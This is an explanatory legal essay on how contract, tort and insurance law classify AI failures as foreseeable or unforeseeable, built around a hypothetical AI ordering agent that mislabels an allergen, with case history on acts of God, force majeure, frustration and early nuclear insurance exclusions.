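# How insurance markets and contract law classify AI failures as foreseeable or unforeseeable

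## What foreseeable means in contract, tort and insurance

Foreseeability is a legal standard that courts use to decide how far people are responsible for events they did not plan. An event is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the party's position would have anticipated it. Courts apply the standard differently in contract, tort and insurance disputes, varying whose foresight matters, the date at which it is judged and how much detail must have been foreseeable. The same failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can therefore be foreseeable for one purpose and unforeseeable for another.

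A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A party that does not do what it promised is in breach and normally owes damages, even if it took every care. A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on any agreement, so a stranger can sue for it. The most common tort is negligence, which is carelessness that harms someone the defendant had a duty to protect. Under strict liability, the defendant pays without proof of carelessness, as sellers of defective products often must.

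An insurer takes on someone else's losses for a price, the premium, and pays no more than the policy limit. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as stock ruined in a fire. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending against their claims. In the AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024), a year of liability cover for the City of Kirkland, Washington, and its neighbourhood associations cost $4,153. Another liability policy, in the files of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2016), had limits of $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total. The usual American form of liability insurance is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which covers other people's claims for bodily injury and property damage.

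Suppose a food wholesaler supplies a supermarket chain with own-label curry sauce. Their contract names an approved producer and requires accurate allergen labels. The wholesaler leaves its ordering to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that places orders and fills in label data without a person approving each step. After the model's developer updates it, the agent moves the order to a cheaper producer, whose recipe contains ground cashews, and reuses the old label, which lists no nuts. A shopper with a nut allergy eats the sauce and spends a week in hospital. The supermarket removes the sauce from its shelves and loses two weeks of sales. It also loses an airline catering deal that the wholesaler knew nothing about.

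### Excuse: events that release a party from its promise

The wholesaler might argue that the update released it from the contract. For sales of goods in the United States, the main rule is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted. Under New York's version, which the State Senate publishes as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, late delivery or non-delivery is not a breach if performance has become impracticable through "a contingency the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract. English courts can end a contract on related grounds under the doctrine of frustration.

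The official comment to the section, which the D.C. Council publishes with its enactment, limits the excuse to unforeseen circumstances that the parties did not contemplate when they made the contract. A rise in cost is not enough by itself, but a war, an embargo or the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply can be. The excuse does not apply if the contingency was "sufficiently foreshadowed at the time of contracting" to be one of the ordinary risks of the business.

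Foreseeability here concerns the event that interfered with performance, and the comment does not specify how precisely the parties must have foreseen it. This matters because anyone can foresee that software will sometimes go wrong, but hardly anyone could foresee that this agent would swap this sauce on this night. A seller seeking an excuse will therefore describe the event narrowly, while a buyer will describe it broadly.

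Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when stated events beyond its control prevent it from performing. These clauses grew out of the defence of act of God, which covers natural events that reasonable care could not have foreseen or prevented. *Use the Force?* (Robinson, Selman and colleagues, 2020) reports that many American courts require proof of unforeseeability only for events that the clause does not list. It cites a Texas appeal court's 2018 decision in *TEC Olmos v. ConocoPhillips*, under which a party relying on a listed event need not show that it was unforeseeable. Either way, the party seeking to be excused usually has to prove that the event was beyond its control and was not its fault.

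On these rules the wholesaler would probably lose. Developers update their models routinely, and the wholesaler knew that its agent ran on one. The comment to section 2-615 allows for the failure of an agreed source of supply, provided that the seller took "all due measures" to assure itself that the source would not fail. But here the agent stopped ordering from the approved producer, which had not failed. If the contract had a force majeure clause listing "software failure", the wholesaler would not have to argue about foreseeability, though it would still have to explain why nobody checked a change of producer.

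### Remoteness: which losses a contract breaker must pay for

After a breach of contract, a court must decide which of the consequences the party in breach has to pay for. The limit comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which the Court of Exchequer decided in 1854. Millers in Gloucester gave their mill's broken crank shaft to the carriers Pickford & Co. to take to Greenwich, where engineers would use it as the pattern for a new one. The shaft arrived late because of the carriers' neglect, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the millers claimed their lost profits.

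Baron Alderson, giving the judgment, allowed damages for losses that arise naturally, "according to the usual course of things", from such a breach. He also allowed damages for losses that both parties may reasonably be supposed to have contemplated, when they made the contract, as the probable result of the breach. The lost profits met neither test. Most millers who sent off a broken shaft would not have had to stop work, since they might own a spare, and in the court's view nobody had told the carriers that this mill was different. If the carriers had known, they could have bargained for special terms about damages.

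The facts do not fit this easily, because the case report says the millers' servant told the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped. Course notes by Jim Whitney collect the attempts to explain the discrepancy. One is that the court never regarded the conversation as proven. Another, which Charles McCormick put forward in 1935, is that the clerk may have heard of the stoppage without learning that the broken shaft was its only cause, or that the millers had no other shaft.

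English judges later stated the rule in terms of foreseeability. In *Victoria Laundry* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith confined damages to loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen, when the parties made their contract, as "liable to result" from breaking it. Foreseeability is judged at the same date as for excuse, but it now concerns the loss rather than the cause of the breach. It therefore doesn't matter whether the wholesaler could have foreseen the model update. It could certainly have foreseen that mislabelled sauce would come off the shelves and cost the supermarket two weeks of sales, so it owes for those. The airline deal is like the idle mill, and the wholesaler does not pay for it unless the supermarket mentioned it before signing.

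### Negligence: the kind of harm, not its exact course

The shopper has no contract with the wholesaler and must sue in tort. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours, including people they have never met. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to decide how much care is required. A defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a person could check every new recipe for $15,000 a year, and without the check there is a 2% chance each year of an allergic injury costing $2 million. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, which exceeds the cost of the check, so leaving it out is negligent.

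A careless defendant may escape liability for harm of an unexpected kind. The leading authority is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The defendant's employees spilled furnace oil into a bay in New South Wales. The oil congealed on the slipways of a dock, then later caught fire and did far greater damage. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Even so, under a 1921 precedent, *Polemis*, a negligent defendant was liable for every direct consequence of its act.

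The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected *Polemis*. Viscount Simonds wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise", and that responsibility depends on the foresight of the reasonable man. The damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The slight fouling of the slipways could not make the defendant liable for the fire. The judges expressly left the rules of strict liability alone.

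Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords had to decide how broadly to define a "kind" of harm. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone to tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The boy still won, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. It did not matter that the burns happened in an unexpected way or were worse than anyone would have guessed. Lord Reid held that it was no defence that the lamp, a known source of danger, had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

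Fire did the damage in both cases, and a judge who drew the categories more finely could have decided *Hughes* the other way, as the lower Scottish courts had. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine to accept. American courts tend to be at least as generous to claimants. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid. The court held that nobody need have anticipated the "precise manner" of the event. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, uses that case to argue that developers are unlikely to escape liability merely because they could not predict exactly how their software would respond to misuse.

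This makes the strangeness of the agent's behaviour largely irrelevant to the wholesaler's liability, because allergen labels exist to prevent allergic reactions and one occurred. The wholesaler would do better to argue that it was careful, for instance because it checked new recipes and the cheaper producer lied about this one. Even that may not help if the shopper can bring a strict liability claim for a defective product, since care is no defence to such a claim.

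### Fortuity: what counts as an accident for an insurer

The wholesaler will pass the shopper's claim to its liability insurer, and the foreseeability of the harm seems to weigh against coverage. Insurance covers only fortuitous losses, meaning losses that are accidental from the insured's standpoint. A standard commercial general liability (CGL) policy applies to an "occurrence", defined as an accident, including continuous or repeated exposure to much the same harmful conditions. Until 1986 the definition also required that the insured neither expected nor intended the injury. That year the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms, moved this wording into a separate exclusion.

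Negligence requires foreseeable harm. If "accident" meant something unforeseeable, no negligent act could be an accident, and liability insurance would not cover the ordinary carelessness that people buy it for. The Supreme Court of Hawai‘i addressed this problem in *Aloha Petroleum, LTD. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (2024). Honolulu and Maui had sued Aloha, a petrol seller, and larger oil companies over damage from climate change, alleging that the companies had known of the danger for decades and misled the public. Aloha's insurers argued that harm so foreseeable could not be accidental.

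The court disagreed, and based its answer on how certain the harm was. The cover excludes harm that the insured intended or itself saw as "practically certain". Harm that was only possible, or even probable, can still be an accident. Most negligence claims fall into this second category, because they involve a risk that is plain enough for a reasonable person to guard against but far from sure to materialise. Recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway, falls there too. The court gave the example of a taxi driver who runs a red light while texting and hits a pedestrian, which everyone would call a traffic accident.

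Virginia's highest court took a different view in *AES Corp. v. Steadfast* (2012), a similar climate case. It held that the natural or probable consequences of a deliberate act are not accidental, even if the insured was merely negligent. Justice Mims pointed out this paradox in a separate opinion. If the wholesaler's staff had seen the agent mislabel two products in testing and switched it on regardless, the shopper's injury would very likely still be an accident in Hawai‘i, but the insurer would have a serious argument in Virginia that it was not.

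CGL policies also contain a known-loss rule, which PropertyCasualty360 (2013) traces to the *Montrose* decision in California. The policy does not cover the continuation of injury or damage that the insured, or an employee authorised to give or receive notice of claims, knew had occurred before the policy period began. The test is actual knowledge of harm that has already happened, so a warning that the agent might mislabel something would not trigger the rule. If the shopper fell ill in December and the manager who handles claims knew that month, a policy starting in January would not pay for the continuing illness.

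| Test | Whose view counts | Date | What must have been in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Both parties, as reasonable traders | When they made the contract | The event that prevented performance |
| Remoteness in contract | Both parties, given what each had told the other | When they made the contract | The loss, as a usual or specially notified result of a breach |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the defendant's position | When the defendant acted | The kind of harm, but not its course or extent |
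| Fortuity | In Hawai‘i, the insured itself; in Virginia, a reasonable person | When the insured acted | In Hawai‘i, harm that was practically certain; in Virginia, a natural or probable consequence |
| Known loss (part of fortuity) | The insured or its authorised employee | Before the policy period | Injury or damage that had already occurred |

### Exclusions: what caused the loss

Aloha won the argument about accidents but still lost its cover for the emissions claims. Its later policies excluded injury or damage that would not have happened "but for" the release of pollutants, and the Supreme Court of Hawai‘i held that greenhouse gases are pollutants. How far Aloha had foreseen the damage was irrelevant to whether the exclusion applied. An exclusion removes a cause or kind of loss from the policy, so a court must decide what its words mean and whether the loss falls within them. Courts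 read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, but they do not disregard an exclusion because the loss was unforeseen.

Insurers can add such exclusions by endorsement, a form attached to the policy that changes its standard terms. The Kirkland policy from AmGUARD Insurance Company has endorsements excluding nuclear energy liability, pollution, asbestos, lead and fungus, among other things.

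The wholesaler's cover therefore depends on the terms of its policies as well as on its conduct. The supermarket's lost sales are a financial loss and probably fall outside a CGL policy. The cost of scrapping the jars is the wholesaler's own loss, which is a matter for first-party insurance. A CGL policy is meant to cover claims like the shopper's injury. But if the insurer has added one of the AI exclusions that came into use after the start of 2025, and a court finds that the wording covers the agent's error, the insurer may owe nothing even for the injury.

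## Acts of God and force majeure clauses, 1785 to 2022

Act of God began as a defence for people who were liable for losses even when they were not at fault. Under English law, a common carrier, which transports goods for anyone willing to pay, was liable for any loss or damage to the goods on the way, however careful it had been. The only exceptions were for acts of God and of the king's enemies.

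### Carriers and floods

In *Forward v Pittard* (1785), a fire that started about a hundred yards away spread to the booth where a carrier had stored a customer's hops and destroyed them. Lord Mansfield made the carrier pay because lightning had not started the fire, even though the carrier had not been negligent. Whether the carrier could have foreseen the fire made no difference. Mansfield confined the act of God exception to accidents that "could not happen by the intervention of man", such as storms and lightning. Story's *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts* quotes his reasoning that a strict rule discourages litigation and collusion, and spares courts from inquiring into "circumstances impossible to be unravelled".

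Chief Justice Lowrie criticized this test in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Hays v. Kennedy* (1862), which concerned cargo on a steamboat that sank after another boat carelessly ran into it. He pointed out that people play some part in nearly every loss at sea, since they choose the route that leads into the storm and make the masts that break in it. The oldest use of "act of God" he found in the English law books, from 1581, referred to a man's death. Lowrie thought the phrase ought to cover any accident that proper care could not avoid. He did not have to decide the point, because the bill of lading, the carrier's contract with the cargo owner, excluded liability for "the unavoidable dangers of the river navigation", which covered a collision that was not the carrier's fault. The contract thus excused the carrier where the common law might not have, as force majeure clauses do today.

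English judges moved some way towards Lowrie's view in *Nugent v Smith* (1876). A mare travelling by steamship from London to Aberdeen died of injuries caused partly by rough weather and partly by her own panic. Nobody on board had been negligent, and the Court of Appeal excused the carrier. A later judgment in the CML CMI Database of maritime cases treats as authoritative Lord Justice James's test that the accident must be due to natural causes "directly and exclusively, without human intervention", and that reasonable foresight and care could not have prevented it. Lord Justice Mellish said that the event had to be irresistible.

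Later that year Mellish gave judgment in *Nichols v Marsland*, where the damage had not been irresistible. The defendant owned a chain of artificial lakes that had never done any harm. On 18 June 1872, after exceptionally heavy rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off county bridges downstream. Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner who collects something dangerous on the land is strictly liable if it escapes, so the owner's care in maintaining the lakes was not a sufficient defence. The jury found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood, though someone who had anticipated it might have prevented the damage. Mellish treated this as a finding of act of God, so she was not liable. He added that she might have been at fault if the flood had been no greater than earlier ones that were likely to recur.

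Two judges disagreed about this reasoning in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). Lord Hobhouse defended it on grounds of causation: the owner could not have anticipated the flood, so her conduct was not a proximate cause of the damage. Lord Hoffmann wrote that damage triggered by heavy rain is usually still a consequence of the risk created by storing the water, and that a serious attempt to make enterprises pay for their own risks would not exempt damage with natural triggers. He also noted an 1871 judgment in which Chief Baron Kelly treated a rat gnawing through a wooden gutter box as an act of God.

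By 1917 the House of Lords had become much less willing to accept that a flood was an act of God. In *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway*, a Scottish town had buried a stream in a culvert to make a children's playground, and had built a paddling pool that blocked about half the flow into the culvert. The area flooded in 1909, and in August 1912 an extraordinary storm sent water down the road and onto railway property. In the companion appeal, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*, the rain lasted little more than an hour, but water collected behind a railway's retaining wall and brought it down. The Lords accepted that the flood was extraordinarily violent but still held the town liable. They reasoned that such floods come from time to time, and that anyone who replaces a natural channel must build something that can cope with them.

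The Greenock works had obstructed a natural stream and had already flooded once, whereas the lakes in *Nichols* had stood safely for years. The rainfall in the two cases is hard to tell apart. The Lords in 1917 also broadened what a defendant has to foresee, from a flood of the size the 1876 jury had considered to extraordinary floods in general, which anyone can expect sooner or later.

### How records and forecasts narrow the defence

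American courts kept the defence and broke it into elements. The defendant must prove that the event was natural, grave and unforeseeable, and that it was the only cause of the loss. *Industrial accidents, natural disasters and 'act of God'* (Faure, Liu and Wibisana, 2015) traces these elements through more than a century of decisions. In *Sabine Towing* (1981), a vessel on the Hudson struck an unknown object while the river was swollen with melted snow, and spilled oil. Its owner wanted the government to repay $113,943 in clean-up costs, but the court did not regard a spring thaw, or an object in the water, as a grave natural disaster.

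Courts can judge gravity only by comparison with earlier events, so that element tends to merge into unforeseeability. The California Supreme Court held in 1936 that several days of heavy rain were not an act of God, although the volume may have been a regional record. Heavy rain was characteristic of the region, and the court saw no threshold above which it became a different kind of event. In North Dakota, however, a 1971 decision accepted the defence for rainfall more than twice the maximum expected once in a hundred years.

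Nebraska's highest court said in 1907 that if unusually heavy rain has fallen occasionally, even at irregular intervals, a builder must foresee that it may fall again. A disaster that qualifies as an act of God therefore makes the next one of the same size less likely to qualify. Keeping better records has a similar effect, because a flood is not unprecedented if an old newspaper describes one just as large.

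Forecasts also make bad weather foreseeable, over a shorter period. In *Liberian Poplar Transports* (1992), a shipowner blamed an oil spill on a storm that it said had been poorly forecast and that the ship's watch could not have seen coming. The court rejected a subjective test and held that the owner should have anticipated the storm, because there was a forecast and some indication of bad weather an hour before the storm struck. The operator in *Apex Oil* (2002) had an even weaker case because it had taken barges into a flooded Mississippi with an underpowered tug after receiving full warning of the conditions.

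How precisely an earthquake must be foreseen depends on the precaution at issue. A South Carolina court accepted an earthquake as an act of God in 1888, though the claimant did not dispute the point. A century later William Flatt and Wesley Kliner, whom Faure and colleagues cite, argued that the defence should no longer succeed for earthquakes. Scientists still could not predict the day of an earthquake, but they could estimate the chance of one in an active fault zone over a given period, and earthquake-resistant construction added relatively little to the cost of a building. Such an estimate is too rough for deciding when to evacuate but precise enough for deciding how strong to make a wall.

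The sole-cause element is stricter, at least in its wording. Many courts reject the defence if the defendant's negligence combined with the natural event. Some go further, such as a Kentucky court that held in 1931 that if people take any part in causing the harm, including by failing to act, "the whole occurrence is thereby humanized" and the defence fails. Taken literally, that rule would abolish the defence, for the reason Lowrie gave in 1862. The negligence rule is easier to apply because it requires a court to find fault, not merely human involvement.

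Climate change raises doubts about whether extreme weather is natural in origin or unforeseeable. Jill Fraley, in an article that Faure and colleagues discuss, argues that the law can no longer sharply separate human acts from natural ones when human activity influences the climate. In National Magazine's *Coping with foreseeable events* (2019), the Calgary lawyer Alex MacWilliam wonders whether floods and wildfires can still count as unforeseeable given recent events and the science. These are predictions about future disputes, not holdings, and the magazine article notes that Canada's Supreme Court had not heard a force majeure case in decades, partly because most such disputes go to arbitration. The older cases nevertheless support these predictions, because if occasional past floods are enough to make another foreseeable, a scientific finding that floods are becoming more frequent would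 help the claimant.

### Frustration and impracticability

Outside the law of common carriers, English law generally held people to their contracts whatever happened until the nineteenth century. *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) changed that. Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a London music hall for four concerts at £100 a day. Less than a week before the first concert, the hall burned down through neither side's fault, and Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. Mr Justice Blackburn held that both sides were excused from performing. They had contracted on the assumption that the hall would continue to exist, so its continued existence was an implied condition of the contract.

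An accidental fire excused the hall's owner, although one had not excused the carrier in 1785. The court considered what the parties had assumed when they made their bargain, not whether the fire had a natural origin, and this became the basis of frustration in English law. The doctrine remained narrow. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to finish 78 houses in eight months for a fixed price, but labour shortages stretched the work to 22 months. The House of Lords refused to release the builder from the contract. Lord Radcliffe explained that hardship or material loss is not enough, and that performance must have become radically different from what the parties had agreed.

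Judge Skelly Wright set out the structure of the American counterpart, impracticability, in *Transatlantic Financing v United States* (1966). In October 1956 the United States hired a ship to carry wheat from Texas to Iran, a voyage of about 10,000 miles through the Suez Canal. Egypt had nationalised the canal that summer, and fighting closed it within days of the ship's departure. The ship went round the Cape of Good Hope, about 3,000 miles further, and its operator claimed $43,972 on top of the price of about $306,000.

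Wright required that something unexpected had happened, that neither the contract nor custom had allocated the risk of it to one side, and that it had made performance commercially impracticable. He wrote that "foreseeability or even recognition of a risk does not necessarily prove its allocation", because people leave things they can foresee out of a contract when bargaining over every one would take too long. His view of foreseeability is looser than the "sufficiently foreshadowed" test in the official comment to section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The operator still lost, because the extra cost was about 14% of the price and the ship, crew and wheat were all fit for the longer route. Wright added that shipowners were at least as able as the government to insure against the closure, and perhaps more so.

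### What a force majeure clause adds

Parties can replace these doctrines with their own list of excusing events, but they then have to settle whether a listed event must also be unforeseeable. Eastern Air Lines sued the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas for delivering about ninety aircraft late during the Vietnam War, when the American government was pressing suppliers to put military orders first. The contract excused delays due to government acts and priorities. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million after the trial judge instructed it that delays were excused only if they arose from events that were not reasonably foreseeable. In 1976 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that a seller can rely on an event specifically named in the contract whether or not it was foreseeable. The court still required events to be unforeseeable if they were covered only by general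 words such as "causes beyond the seller's control".

This is the sensible reading of most lists, since people name strikes and wars because they can foresee them, but not every court has followed it. In *Gulf Oil v FERC* (1983), a gas producer relied on a clause that covered mechanical breakdowns, and the Third Circuit would not excuse breakdowns that happened often enough for the producer to plan around them. Norton Rose Fulbright, an international law firm, found that courts were still divided over catch-all wording when the coronavirus pandemic began, with some adding a foreseeability requirement that the contract did not contain. The firm observed that here too the answer depended on how broadly the event was described, since viral outbreaks in general were foreseeable in 2019, but a pandemic that closed most of the world's offices was harder to foresee.

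New York's leading case involved a failure of the insurance market. In 1980 the Kel Kim Corporation leased an empty supermarket in Clifton Park to run as a roller-skating rink. The lease required it to carry public liability insurance of at least $500,000 for injury to one person and $1 million for any single accident. Kel Kim complied for almost six years, but in November 1985 its insurer gave notice that it would not renew the policy. The insurer was unsure of the finances of its reinsurer, the company that insured part of its risk. Many American liability insurers were then raising prices steeply or withdrawing from whole lines of business. Kel Kim said it had tried everywhere and no insurer would write more than $500,000 of cover for any skating rink. The landlord served a notice of default the day after the old policy expired. Kel Kim found a $500,000 policy in March 1986 but did not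 obtain the full cover until August 1987.

Kel Kim first argued that impossibility excused the gap in its insurance. In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals held that impossibility requires an event that the party could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. Kel Kim had specifically promised to keep the insurance and could have foreseen that cover might become unavailable.

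The second argument rested on the lease's force majeure clause, which listed labour disputes, inability to procure materials, failure of utility service, government restrictions, riots, war, bad weather and acts of God, "or other similar causes" beyond a party's control. The list did not include insurance, and the court limited the catch-all to events of the same kind as those listed, which in its view all concerned day-to-day operations on the premises. The insurance was meant to protect the landlord's finances for as long as the tenant chose to keep a public rink open.

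The second half of that reasoning is debatable, since a rink that cannot get insurance has an operating problem much like one that cannot get electricity. But the result has lasted. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a company that promises its customers it will stay insured against a risk that insurers are ceasing to cover bears the risk that no one will sell it a policy.

A pandemic could satisfy the same strict test. Phillips, an auction house, had promised the dealer JN Contemporary Art at least $5 million for a painting by Rudolf Stingel, to be auctioned in New York in May 2020. Phillips postponed the sale when the state restricted businesses, and then terminated the agreement. The contract allowed this if circumstances beyond the parties' reasonable control postponed the auction, "including, without limitation," natural disaster, fire, flood, strike, war and several other calamities.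 In *JN Contemporary Art v Phillips Auctioneers* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit applied *Kel Kim* and found for Phillips. The court reasoned that a pandemic, though not listed in the clause, resembled the natural and social disruptions that were. Pandemic claims under insurance policies depended instead on what each policy covered and excluded.

Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording as written, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a law-firm guide to construction and supply contracts. This does not always help the party seeking to be excused. In *Simon Property v Regal* (2022), a Delaware court read a broad clause as placing the risk of unforeseeable events on a shopping mall tenant, so the tenant still owed rent for the period when the government had closed the building.

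New York and Delaware generally do not treat financial hardship alone as force majeure. The guide recommends that the parties state whether an event must be unforeseeable and, if so, as of what date. A shortage of memory chips may count as an unforeseen supply disruption under a contract signed before the shortage, but is unlikely to count under one signed after the shortage became widely known.

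French law, by contrast, includes foreseeability in its general rule. Under article 1218 of the Civil Code, force majeure is an event beyond the debtor's control that the debtor could not reasonably have foreseen when the contract was made. It must also prevent performance and have effects that appropriate measures could not avoid. A temporary obstacle normally suspends the obligation, and a permanent one ends the contract. In 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal held that a computer virus was not force majeure because it was neither unforeseeable nor irresistible. The virus was the work of outsiders, but a business knows that viruses exist and can keep backups. Quebec's code also requires the event to be unforeseeable and irresistible. The Montreal lawyer Benjamin Gross explains in National Magazine that the event must also be external to the party relying on it. A company would struggle to show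 that a fault in its own software was external.

### Who should bear an unforeseen loss

Economists analyze these excuses by the incentives they create. In the standard model that Faure and colleagues use, *x* is the amount of care someone takes, *w* the cost of each unit of care, *A* the harm an accident would do, and *p(x)* the probability of that accident, which falls as care increases. The expected social cost, *wx + p(x)A*, is lowest where *w = −p′(x)A*, meaning that one more unit of care costs as much as the expected harm it avoids. If a disaster would cause the same harm however careful anyone was, *p′(x)* is zero, and making the defendant pay will not increase care. It may only discourage a useful activity.

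That justifies a defence for unpreventable harm, but not for every accident that a natural event sets off. The operator of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant could not control the tsunami of March 2011, but it could control the position of the generators. Both the main and the reserve generators for the cooling system stood low down on a site exposed to tsunamis. Where negligence only increased the chance or the size of the harm, Faure and colleagues suggest making the defendant pay a share of the loss that matches the increase. Under the courts' sole-cause rule, the defendant bears the whole loss once negligence has contributed.

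Foreseeability complicates the model because people can influence how much they foresee. The legal economist Steven Shavell observed that liability cannot make people guard against a danger they haven't thought of. But excusing them for overlooking it also weakens their reason to look. Omri Ben-Shahar has likewise argued that liability for unforeseen harm may prompt people to investigate the consequences of their actions. Courts partly address this problem by judging what a reasonable person would have foreseen. This standard removes any benefit from staying ignorant of well-known risks, but it is less effective for risks that nobody has studied yet.

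Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977) that if a contract does not allocate a risk, a court should place the loss on the "superior risk bearer". Under their test, the party that failed to perform should pay if it could have prevented the event at reasonable cost. If neither party could have, the loss should fall on the cheaper insurer, usually the party better able to estimate the likelihood of the event and the size of the loss, and to buy insurance or spread the loss over many transactions. The court should excuse the non-performing party only if the other party was better placed to bear the risk.

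The test explains *Transatlantic* well, since a shipping company knows its routes and can insure its voyages. It also fits *Kel Kim*, because only the tenant ran the rink and could close it. It works less well for *Taylor v Caldwell*. The owner of the hall was better placed to estimate the chance of a fire, but only the concert promoter knew what a cancelled concert would cost him. When each party knows one of these things, a court has to decide which matters more, usually years later and without the figures. If the parties cannot predict that decision, the rule does little to save them the trouble of negotiating.

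George Triantis argued in 1992 that parties can allocate a risk without foreseeing its specific cause. A seller who agrees to a fixed price takes on the broad risk that costs will rise, and can charge for it, even if it never imagined the particular war or invention that raises them. On this view, contracts leave few risks unallocated, and courts should rarely excuse a party because an event was unforeseen. The argument is persuasive for costs and prices, where past movements give some idea of the range. It is weaker for a new kind of failure that could cost more than anything either party has experienced, because neither would know what to charge.

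In *Transco*, a strict liability case in tort, the defendant's side suggested to the House of Lords that the rule was unnecessary now that people can insure their property. Lord Hobhouse disagreed. He said that insurance costs money, that some risks cannot be insured at a price a business can afford, and that the person who creates and controls a risk should pay the premium. His reasoning applies to contracts as well. *Kel Kim* had shown that when the insurance market disappears, there may be no superior insurer, and the loss falls on whoever made the promise.

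### Machines that people make and run

In 1850, in an early case on whether a machine's failure could be an act of God, the Court of Appeals of South Carolina considered burst boilers on boats that carried goods. It held that the loss was not an act of God, even if a boiler burst for reasons "beyond human skill and vigilance", because the steam engine is "of human invention, construction and employment". Anyone who used such power had to answer for its safety, and the obligation was stronger the more dangerous the power was.

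In the passage that Story reproduces, the court also presumed that a boiler had been inadequate or misused if the cause of its explosion remained unclear. It reasoned that the witnesses might be dead and that the survivors had good reason not to admit a mistake. Lord Mansfield had worried in the same way about losses that only the carrier could explain.

An AI system is made and used by people, so its errors are not acts of God, even when they are surprising and no one can explain them. A flood that disables a data centre might qualify, but the operator would have to show that the flood was exceptional for that place and that missing backups or a poor choice of site did not contribute to the loss. The doctrines of frustration and impracticability leave more room to argue that an AI failure excuses performance, because they have not required a natural cause since *Taylor v Caldwell*. The argument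 is still difficult, because a business that relies on software usually knows that it can fail, and can switch it off, supervise it or arrange a substitute.

A well-drafted force majeure clause that names AI model failure could still excuse a supplier whose model fails. In New York, a clause that lists only storms, strikes and wars, followed by "other similar causes", probably would not. Even with the right wording, the supplier would have to prove that the failure was beyond its control. That is harder for a company that chose the model and decided how much autonomy to give it than for one whose warehouse was struck by lightning.

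## How insurers excluded nuclear, pollution, terrorism and virus losses, 1957 to 2021

A business that has no excuse for breaking a contract, or that owes damages in tort, may still have insurance for the loss. That depends on the policy's wording, which insurers can change at renewal. Between 1958 and 2006, American insurers wrote exclusions for nuclear accidents, pollution, terrorism and viruses. Their standard policies had at least partly covered all four because they contained little or no wording about them. Insurers might have added the exclusions because nobody could foresee such losses, or because the losses had become foreseeable and looked too large and too correlated to insure, meaning that a single cause could hit many policyholders at once.

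### Nuclear accidents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, and liability insurers soon received inquiries about cover of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, Butler recalls that a $5 million limit was "a big deal" at the time and guesses that insurers worldwide could have offered no more than $20 million for any one risk.

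The possible damage was far greater. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, published a study of a complete meltdown at a large reactor. It estimated 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the chance of a serious accident, while others suggested between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

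Insurers could therefore foresee the accident but not estimate its probability, and no single company could have paid for it. In 1956 they formed two pools, one of 141 investor-owned companies and one of 105 mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Together the pools offered $60 million of cover per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 added $500 million of government indemnity above the insurance that a reactor operator had to carry, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Even with the pools' full cover, the cap was 8% of the worst property damage in the study. The protection covered anyone who might be liable, including the owner of an aeroplane that crashed into a reactor.

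In March 1958, insurers began attaching a nuclear exclusion to all their business liability policies. The 1959 revision, which Butler reproduces, removed cover for nuclear injury or damage if a pool policy or the government indemnity also protected the policyholder. It also excluded the hazards of a policyholder's own reactors, spent fuel and reactor waste. Ordinary policies still covered uranium mining and the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and industry.

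The exclusion was mainly meant to keep an insurer from paying several times for one accident. This could have happened to a pool member that had also insured a reactor's designer and suppliers under ordinary policies. Reinsurers faced the same problem on a larger scale and put matching exclusions in their own contracts, so an insurer that left the exclusion out probably went without reinsurance. The exclusion is still in use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, states that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them.

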